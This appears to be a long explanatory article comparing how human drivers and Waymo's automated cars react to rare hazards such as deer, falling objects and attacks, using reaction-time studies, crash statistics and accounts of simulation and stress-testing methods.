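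Other facts change from second to second. Rear-facing sensors can measure how fast traffic is approaching, and microphones can pick up a siren. The software should also keep reconsidering whether to stay stopped. If the car is still in a live lane after a minute, the risk of staying has grown, and it may now be better to move slowly to the next side street. The risk of staying also grows when attackers are holding riders in a stopped car, although the danger there is to the people inside.

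The car also depends on information from its own company. If staff will take ten minutes to answer, the software should have that estimate before it commits the car to waiting in an intersection. If 30 other taxis are heading for the same car park, the company should send the next one elsewhere.

People at the scene often know things the sensors can't detect, such as which way to roll a car off someone's foot or which street an ambulance needs, but they currently have few ways to communicate them. The officer in Austin had to scan a code and wait for a reply before he could clear the road, and the police behind Slade's taxi could only keep following while someone shouted.

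## Who reacts better, a human driver or the machine?

Whether the machine reacts better depends on which human driver it is compared with. Human drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a machine can beat the average partly by monitoring the road all the time. An alert driver is harder to beat, and a careful one may have slowed down before anything went wrong, which makes a quick reaction less important.

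### How quickly people brake

A driver's reaction time usually means the time from the appearance of a hazard to the start of braking or steering. The standard figures come from Green's 2000 review. According to the summary in *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when they fully expect to brake, about 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise, such as something suddenly entering their path. Road and track tests in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* gave a slightly lower average for an unexpected object, about 1.1 seconds.

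Summala objected that people react faster when they have to, in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough. Markkula and colleagues tested this on recordings of 116 real crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a driver closed in on the vehicle ahead. They measured urgency by looming, which is how fast an object grows in the driver's view. If the object takes up an angle θ, and that angle is growing at a rate θ̇, then

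*urgency* = θ̇/θ

A hazard's urgency can be measured by how fast it appears to grow, which is roughly one divided by the number of seconds left before a collision. A deer standing 60 metres ahead of a car doing 55 mph appears to grow by about 41% a second, and at 30 metres by 82%. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the urgency reached a threshold, and sooner when the urgency was higher. Many of the long reaction times in older studies probably include a period when the hazard was visible but did not yet look urgent.

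Human reaction times also vary a great deal. In a 2021 study of real crashes and near-crashes, described on Green's website, Visual Expert, average reaction times ranged from 1.6 to 2.1 seconds, with standard deviations of about 1.5 seconds. Drivers reacted fastest in the most severe crashes, probably because those were the most urgent.

None of these studies gives a separate figure for deer or moose, so applying them to animals is partly guesswork. A driver who has just seen one deer cross probably reacts in close to 0.7 seconds, like someone expecting to brake, while a driver who has seen nothing for an hour may need 1.5 seconds. At 55 mph, the car travels about 20 metres in that extra time. At night the driver also has to notice the animal first, and someone looking at the radio may not react at all.

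### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a mathematical model of a driver who is sober, awake and looking at the hazard. It calls this model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model predicts when such a driver would react.

The difficulty is knowing when to start the clock. A deer on the verge may be in view for ten seconds before it does anything that calls for braking. The Waymo researchers start the clock at the first surprising evidence, meaning the first thing that contradicts what the driver expected. They note a second moment when the evidence has become conclusive, and call the interval between the two the ramp-up time. They then fitted a straight line to recordings of real drivers:

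*response time* = 0.63 s + 0.47 × *ramp-up time*

If a deer bolts, its direction is clear almost at once, and the model driver responds in a little over 0.6 seconds. If it walks slowly towards the lane and its direction takes two seconds to become clear, the model driver responds about 1.6 seconds after the deer's first step.

The line is based on only 36 events, all of which involved closing in on a vehicle ahead. The researchers examined 60 events but left out 14 in which the driver had looked away, one with a drowsy driver, five in which the driver never responded, and a few with technical problems. These exclusions are right for a model of an attentive driver, but they also show how often real drivers are not attentive. Ramp-up time accounted for about 30% of the variation in response times among the 36 events.

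Engström and colleagues then checked the model against four driving-simulator studies that it had not been fitted to.

| Ramp-up time | Average response of real drivers | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The predictions explain 62% of the variation between the studies, which is fairly good given that three of the four studies had longer ramp-up times than any event used to build the model. But four averages are a small test. The model reacted faster than the real drivers in three of the studies, so if anything it sets a demanding standard for a machine. It has never been tested against drivers who met an animal.

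A more general version calculates surprise instead of relying on people to mark it on video. Software assigns a probability to each thing another road user might do, and the surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the model driver gave a deer a 1% chance of stepping out and it does, the surprise is 4.6, compared with 0.7 if the chance was 50%. Surprise builds up over time, and the model driver brakes when the total passes a threshold. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) suggests that an automated car could also calculate surprise as it drives.

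A driver who thinks the deer may well step out will probably have slowed down already. The response model applies only once there is an emergency, so it can estimate how fast an attentive person would brake from a given speed, but not whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed.

Waymo uses the model driver as a pass mark when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model driver responds faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, which makes the pedestrian and cyclist tests stricter.

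### The driver in UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, sets the conditions for approving Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. A system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and "preventable" means that a competent, careful human driver could have prevented it. The regulation therefore includes models of such a driver.

The main driver model follows fixed steps and cannot steer. When a vehicle in the next lane starts to move across, the model driver ignores it until it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, but brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The braking reaches 7.6 metres per second squared after a further 0.6 seconds. A second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, also cannot steer,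 but it predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compares human drivers with computer models in 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. The researchers removed the driver's braking from each recording and let a model take over. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

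The step-by-step model usually braked later than the real drivers, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and crashed three times. In all three crashes the other vehicle moved across quickly, but the model waited as long as it would have for a slow one. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers. In five cases it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

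The real drivers had an advantage, because they avoided a crash in all 38 recordings. But crashes made up less than 0.5% of the cut-ins that the researchers started from, so this can't explain much of the result. The drivers were also younger than average and probably no more careful than most, which makes the "competent" model's later reaction a more serious flaw. A system judged against a model that is too slow could be excused for crashes that ordinary people avoid, while a system judged against one that brakes too early could fail because of crashes that nobody could have prevented.

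Even if someone corrects the regulation's models, they offer little help with an animal or an attack. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that they cover only three types of scenario: a vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. The rule about leaving the lane's centre can't be applied to a moose, because a moose doesn't keep to a lane.

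The choice of human driver model makes a large difference when something appears suddenly. At 55 mph, a car travels about 15 metres in the 0.63 seconds that Waymo's quickest model driver takes to react, 28 metres in the 1.15 seconds of the regulation's driver, and 37 metres in Green's 1.5 seconds. A machine that took one second to react would be slower than Waymo's model driver but faster than the other two.

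### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and run across the road between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and a remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

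Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company calls this a significant reduction in the impact's severity. That is fair if the model is right, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

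NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution". The car hit the child during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful person might have seen all this and driven more slowly than the car's 17 mph, although the limit was 25. A 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres before the point of impact.

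Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slower approach would have helped. If the model human took 0.63 seconds to respond and both drivers braked at 7 metres per second squared, the girl came into view about 6 metres ahead, and the car began braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have. The table uses the same distance and delays for other approach speeds.

| Approach speed | Speed at which the car reaches her | Speed at which the attentive human reaches her |
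|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

At any given speed, the car does at least as well as the human. But a human who approached at 13 mph would have stopped in time, and so would the car at 15 mph. These speeds are estimates based on a company's rounded figures, and different assumptions would shift them by about 1 mph. She was also nearly past the car, since she came from its left and its right side hit her, so a car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her.

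The top row supports Waymo's argument. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs says that Waymos obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that local opinion was divided, with critics wanting the service suspended and some local advocates taking Waymo's side.

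The car probably reacted faster than an attentive driver would have, but a very careful driver would probably have been going slower. Waymo's comparison can't show whether the car should have slowed down, because it assumes the human was driving at the same speed. NHTSA is also examining how the car behaves near schools and what it did after the impact. As of early September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the crash and had not determined the cause.

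### Crashes per million miles

The best independent comparison of crash rates is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS release of July 2026. The researchers' main problem was that companies report scrapes that people never mention to anyone. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and they then excluded those on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736 with a usable description, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

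The researchers judged that 159 crashes were, or might be, serious enough. Of these, 64 happened during about 50 million miles of travel by driverless Waymos. The researchers compared them with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

| Crashes per million miles | Driverless Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
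| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Involved a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, though allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were almost equal, but the comparison covers few miles. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people. Waymo's very low rate of running into vehicles ahead is based on only two crashes, but people do this so often that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

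Judging which crashes a person would report is subjective, though the researchers counted every "maybe", which worked against Waymo. The injury rates are less comparable than the overall rates, because 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car "safe", since the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

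Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction means about three such crashes instead of an expected 58.

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on which human crash rate is used. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo's figure adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area and counts only crashes reported to the police. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable in principle, but they multiply the human rate by about five. Waymo's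 own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half of even the lower human figure, so Waymo has the lower rate with or without the adjustments.

In an older study, from 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles that had happened in similar conditions. The results suggested that automated vehicles did better in most conditions but had about five times the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk, which would matter for avoiding deer. This is weak evidence about today's taxis, because the study used older vehicles and compared crashes with other crashes rather than with miles driven. But the newer data don't rule out the weakness. In the institute's study, 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, but nobody outside the company knows what share of Waymo's miles was driven in the dark.

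### Why averages don't settle rare cases

An automated car can handle one rare hazard much worse than people do and still crash far less often overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have one crash of some unusual kind every 50 million miles, and that a machine has ten. Over the 50 million miles of the institute's study, the machine would have nine extra crashes, raising its total from 64 to 73. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance.

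The cars may also never have encountered the hazard during the miles studied. Both comparisons leave out freeways, where people drop objects from overpasses and where the Ohio and Kentucky gunmen shot at most of their targets. Neither has a separate category for animals, and city streets have few deer. Even if a kind of crash had never happened in 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles. For most rare hazards, nobody has a reliable human rate to compare with that.

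An attack on a stationary taxi may not appear in crash statistics. Doug Fulop spent six minutes in a Waymo while a man punched its windows, and that trip still counts as crash-free when safety is measured in crashes per mile.

### Five hazards compared

The machine's clearest advantage is that it monitors the road continuously. If an object fell 6 metres from a bridge, a driver who took 1.1 seconds to react, the measured average, would begin to brake just as it landed. A machine that responded in half a second, which is an assumed figure, would have time to slow a little. But quick computing doesn't guarantee a quick response. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her and still braked too late.

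The machine can also watch every direction at once and measure distance in the dark. A human driver understands more of what is going on. They can recognise a threat from a shout or a raised fist, and could have asked the woman crouching beside the Waymo in the KitKat case what she was looking for. People also misread situations, like the drivers who mistook gunshots for road noise, but they can reason about ones they have never met before.

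Human drivers are also freer than automated cars to break traffic rules. A driver under attack can creep forward, mount the kerb or run a red light, and explain it to the police afterwards. A company has to decide in advance when thousands of its cars may do the same, and it will be held responsible for every mistake. This freedom helps only if the driver uses it well, and a panicking driver may hit a bystander.

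The table lists whether a human driver or the machine probably reacts better. "Measured" means someone recorded the times or distances. "Argued" means the entry rests on reasoning or on accounts of single incidents. Only two of the 20 entries rest on any measurements, and none comes from a direct test of people and machines on the same hazard.

| Hazard | Speed of reaction | Breadth of view | Understanding of intent | Freedom to break a rule |
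|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer at night | Machine, if it detects the deer (argued) | Machine (measured in one crash, with a pedestrian) | Neither, as deer are hard to predict (argued) | Human, slightly, such as crossing a line to avoid a moose (argued) |
| Cat under the car | No difference, as the car is stationary (argued) | Human, who can get out and look (argued) | Human, who can read the behaviour of people nearby (argued) | No difference, as waiting is usually legal (argued) |
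| Falling object | Machine, by about half a second (human time measured, machine time argued) | Machine, if its sensors cover the space above the road (argued) | Human, slightly, if the thrower is visible (argued) | No difference, as there is too little time (argued) |
| Gunfire | Neither can react to the first bullet (argued) | Machine, if it has suitable microphones (argued) | Human, though often mistaken (argued) | Human (argued) |
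| Attacker at the door | No difference, as there is plenty of time (argued) | Machine, which can watch all sides (argued) | Human (argued) | Human (argued) |

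## How are rare hazards tested?

The simplest way to test a driverless car is to drive it and count what goes wrong. This works for minor scrapes, because a fleet soon has enough of them to estimate how often they happen. But a fleet has to drive a very long way without a rare event before that is much evidence of safety.

Suppose that an event happens on average λ times per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−λ*n*). If a fleet has had none, statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one that would give the fleet only a 5% chance of such luck:

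*e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the operator of a fleet that has driven 3 million miles without hitting a horse can claim with 95% confidence that the fleet hits fewer than one per million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years to drive, running day and night at 25 mph. This is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate equaled the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

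Two aerospace papers had made the same argument almost a quarter of a century earlier, as Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. But it mattered in practice in 2016, when Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo has since passed 270 million driverless miles, so comparing overall death rates is now feasible. It accumulated those miles by carrying the public, much as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had predicted when it warned that nobody might be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

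Automated cars have driven far too few miles to show how safely they handle rare hazards. Crashes involving animals kill about 277 people a year in the United States, or roughly one for every 11 billion miles driven. A fleet would need to drive more than 30 billion miles without such a death to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo's total grew from nearly 200 million miles in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026) to 271.3 million at the end of June. At that pace, 30 billion miles would take well over a century, and most of them would be in cities with few deer.

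The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay fixed. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but notes this assumption. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in the same discussion that each software update may invalidate earlier experience (Koopman, 2025), as may each change in the surroundings. If Waymo updated its software every week and no experience carried over, each version would have about 3.5 million miles behind it. That could rule out a failure rate above one per 1.2 million miles, but not a lower one. In practice, much of the experience must carry over, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, but nobody has a formula for how much.

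### A supply of surprises that doesn't run out

Companies fix the failures they find, so a fleet should improve as it drives. How quickly it improves depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how rare each one is. Imagine two cities in which a car meets a surprise every 10,000 miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once in a million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in a billion miles. A company drives 10 million miles in each city and permanently fixes how its cars handle every kind they meet. In the first city, the cars will almost certainly have met all 100 kinds. In the second, they will have met only about 1% of the kinds, so they will fail almost as often as before.

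Engineers also call a long tail like the second city's a heavy tail. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the cars and fixing each failure. He compared this to studying a lottery by sampling a million tickets. The sample will probably contain no million-dollar prize, although that prize matters more than all the small ones.

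The shape of the real tail is uncertain. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that people discussed the long-tail challenge without rigorously defining it. Still, we have reasons to think the tail is heavy. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, notes that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign means little, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a construction worker, and the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. His team also tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently never trained on rain or construction sites, so its data lacked this clothing even though it is common on the road.

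Koopman adds that attempts to fix a known problem may also fail. He cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymos to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from a system trained end to end.

A company can estimate how many surprises are still to come from the ones it has already logged. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed for codebreaking. If a log contains *N* surprises, and *N*₁ of them are of a kind that appears only once, then

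*chance that the next surprise is of a new kind* ≈ *N*₁/*N*

This is because each surprise in the log can be treated as if it were the next one, and it would be new only if no other surprise in the log is of its kind. If 120 of 1,000 logged surprises are each the only one of their kind, the next surprise has about a 12% chance of being new. If the fleet meets a surprise every 10,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 83,000 miles.

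The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort their surprises. Splitting "animal" into kinds such as "deer turning back at dusk" and "deer following another deer" makes the chance of something new look larger. The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it means little on the day a service opens in a new city. It counts only logged events, so it would miss a cat that the car never detected. Despite these limits, a company could usefully publish the figure every few months with its sorting rules unchanged. A steady fall would be evidence that the company had seen more of the rare hazards its cars are likely to meet.

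### Dummies and virtual traffic on a test track

Engineers can stage a hazard on a closed track as often as they like. They pull a soft pedestrian dummy across the car's path on a moving platform and record when the car brakes and its speed if it hits the dummy. These tests use real sensors, tyres and brakes, which a computer simulation can only approximate.

A convincing dummy deer is harder to build. It needs the right outline for lidar, a body that reflects radio waves like an animal's, and some warmth if the car has a thermal camera. Engineers also choose its path, so the test covers detection and braking but not how well the car predicts an animal's movements. Probably the best-known animal dummy was built for crash tests instead. Magnus Gens, a Swedish engineer, made a moose out of rubber plates so that carmakers could drive into it and see what happened to the windscreen and roof.

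Track tests also involve few runs. If a car stops for a dummy deer 20 times out of 20, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and those runs cover only one deer at one speed in one kind of light.

Virtual traffic makes each run more useful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues drove a real Lincoln around two test tracks in Michigan while a computer simulated the vehicles around it. The Lincoln's software reacted to the simulated vehicles as if they were real. Engineers could send a virtual deer across the track in the same way, with no risk to anyone. This would be a good test of what the car does once it has detected a deer, but how well it tested detection would depend on how realistic the artificial picture of the deer was.

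### Replaying and altering recorded drives

Engineers can test new software on events that a fleet has already recorded. For example, they can feed it the sensor data from a drive in which a deer stepped into the road and check whether it detects the animal sooner than the old version did. Replays are inexpensive and use data from real encounters.

A replay becomes inaccurate when the new software drives differently from the old version. Suppose it brakes at 7 metres per second squared where the old version held its speed. The car should be 3.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 14 metres behind after two, but the recording still shows the road from the old position. The recorded deer also doesn't react to the braking. A plain replay therefore tests perception well, but it is a poor test of anything that unfolds over several seconds.

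To get round this, engineers rebuild the scene in three dimensions and create new views of it. They can then move the deer, delay it or turn day into night. According to Waymo, methods that only reconstruct what the cameras recorded produce faulty images when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because the recording has no information about what was out of view.

Someone also has to decide which changes to make. Saffary and colleagues intended their catalogue of things that can make a car fail to help with this. Its 15 classes are independent, so engineers can add them to an ordinary scene singly or together. They make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, before anyone varies the details. No team can work through that many combinations by hand, which is one reason to let a computer choose.

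### Searching for a crash

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. The program controls everything uncertain in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of others. The method requires a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of how likely each event is, but no information about how the tested system works inside. Lee and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. A variant looks for failures that one system has and another doesn't, which would suit a company comparing two versions of its software.

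*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each step, the program chose the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. It lost points for unlikely choices. If a run ended without a collision, it lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The program soon found collisions, because the simple driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

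The results depend heavily on the model of how likely different movements are. Here, pedestrians kept to their course on average, with deviations that followed a bell curve, and did not react to the car. Koren and colleagues left a more realistic pedestrian model for later work. Deer often run from cars, so a search with this model would find the most likely collision with a deer that behaves unrealistically.

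The original method also wastes effort. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it kept returning to crashes the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car, and to near-copies of crashes it had already found. They made two changes. In one version, the program got full credit only if the car had broken formal rules about safe distances and proper braking. In a separate version, it got more credit for crashes unlike the earlier ones. The car was blameless in most of the crashes found without the rules, but it had behaved improperly in every crash found with them, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the time.

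This filter makes sense for pedestrians but is risky for animals, because deer do run into the sides of cars. Corso and colleagues also judged the car only on what it did after the situation had become dangerous. If a car drives past tall grass at 55 mph and a deer steps out 10 metres ahead, the car may brake faultlessly and still hit it. The search would then discard the crash, even though a lower speed would have prevented it. The search should keep some crashes in which the car reacted perfectly, and engineers should check whether the car was going too fast beforehand.

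### How to make a rare crash common

Stress testing finds ways to fail but doesn't show how often they happen. Feng and colleagues wanted the frequency too. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a hostile move, such as cutting in sharply, at the moments when it was most likely to cause a crash. They then corrected for having made such moves too common. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a sequence of events *x* in real traffic, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, each crash counts as

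*weight* = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Suppose that real drivers make a certain move once in a million chances and simulated drivers make it once in a hundred. A crash that follows from the move then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Averaging these weighted counts over all runs gives the crash rate in ordinary traffic, with far fewer runs than simulating ordinary traffic would take. Feng and colleagues built on this old technique, called importance sampling, by training the hostile drivers without the long stretches in which nothing dangerous could happen, which made up more than 99% of the steps in one experiment.

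The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per run | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

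The researchers checked the accelerated version on the simulated highway by running about 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. It gave the same crash rate, within its precision, and a similar mix of crash types. For the tracks, the comparison relies on calculation, because nobody could drive a real car through 25 million runs. The real car used Autoware, a free driving system, so the results don't show how safe any company's taxi is.

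The method depends on *P*(*x*), which came from large sets of recordings of human drivers. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, and they suggest that others could add conditions such as weather by collecting enough real-world data. For deer, the data would have to show how often the animals bolt, stop or turn back in front of cars. If the simulated deer turn back half as often as real ones, the estimated rate of crashes from turning back will be half the true rate, however many runs the computer makes.

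### An elephant on request

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can generate new scenes. Most simulators contain only what someone has recorded or built. Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program trained on a large and varied collection of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. An engineer can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or have the simulated car take a different route. The model can also use an ordinary dashcam video to simulate what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

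Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Its fleet would need a very long time to record any of these, let alone often. For rare animals, Waymo's method is a real advance over cutting pictures out of web pages and pasting them onto a road.

The announcement gives no figures on how accurate the scenes are. The simulated lidar data are the most doubtful. The model learned what elephants look like from ordinary video, which has no lidar, so it has to extrapolate an elephant's lidar readings from objects that Waymo's sensors have measured. The extrapolation may be very accurate, but if the generator draws deer with slightly clearer outlines than real deer have at dusk, the car could pass the test and still fail to detect a deer on the road.

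Generating a hazard in a simulator also doesn't guarantee that the car can handle it. In February, Waymo published simulated scenes that included a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. In April, one of its taxis drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo has not said whether it had tested the software on floods like that one, so the incident doesn't prove that the simulator failed. It does show why test results are more useful than a list of scenes.

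### The rarest 0.03%

Outside researchers can't use Waymo's simulator, but the company has released recordings of rare driving situations for them to study. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, recorded by eight cameras. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, although that many clips would last about 22. In one trial of the selection method, software reduced 6.4 million miles of driving to 6,888 miles that looked unusual, and people then kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original distance.

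The clips fall into 11 groups. Animals on the road share a group called "foreign object debris" with furniture, broken glass, floods and fires. Much of the selection relied on labels that Waymo's perception software had attached to the recordings. This method is good at finding animals that the software detected but poor at finding those it missed, which are more useful. A language model also searched separately for unusual objects, and people picked some clips by hand, so the clips may include a few animals that the software missed.

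The scoring tries to solve a real problem. When a deer steps out, braking and moving over may both be good responses, and it would be unfair to mark a program down for choosing differently from the recorded driver. So for the critical moment in each clip, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for danger, lawbreaking or a slow reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A program plans where the car will be over the next five seconds. If it stays close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score, *s*. If not, the score shrinks:

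*score* = *s* × 0.1^(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the program's error divided by the permitted error, calculated both along and across the road, with the larger result used. The formula applies only when *m* is above 1. A plan that misses a perfect path by 1.2 times the permitted error scores 6.3. The program receives its best score against any of the three paths, averaged over the points three and five seconds ahead. The minimum score for a clip is 4.

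The permitted errors are generous for a test that includes animals. At 25 mph or more, a plan may put the car up to 7.2 metres too far along the road after five seconds. If the best path stops 5 metres short of a deer, a plan that ends 7 metres further on can get full marks, even though the car would have hit the deer at low speed. The minimum score also hides bad failures. A program that scored 8.5 on nine clips out of ten and drove straight at the hazard on the tenth would average 8.05, which is higher than the 7.986 scored by Poutine, the best of the programs that Xu and colleagues describe.

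The test set is still useful. Scores rose as expected, from 7.14 to 7.39, when the researchers gave a basic program more help, and the usual measure, distance from the recorded path, matched the raters' scores only loosely. But the program only plans once from a recording and never drives, so the test can't show what would have happened next. A separate count of the clips in which the plan would have led to a collision would show more about rare hazards than the average score does.

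### Does a simulated deer behave like a deer?

Most of these methods need a simulated deer, and engineers can check how realistic it is in at least three ways. One is to test its appearance by simulating the scenes in real recordings of deer, then running the same detector on the recordings and the simulations. If the detector finds the real deer at 60 metres and the simulated one at 90, the simulated deer is too easy to detect.

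Simulated movement should also match field measurements that the simulator's makers did not use to build it, such as those from the truck experiments in Ohio. A simulated herd should match the variation in when those deer fled as well as the median, because cars hit the deer that flee late. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen and Huang, 2025) links the variation in how people and automated cars drive to a power law, under which extreme behaviour is far more common than under a bell curve. If the same is true of deer, a simulator that uses bell curves will produce too few of the sudden moves that cause crashes.

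Field data are scarcest for the rare behaviors that matter most. With 2,207 recorded encounters with gazelles in Kazakhstan, the sampling error in the share that crossed in front is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. But only about eight crossed and then crossed back, so the true share that do this could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.7%. A simulator could be wrong by a factor of two about how often this happens and still fit the best data available.

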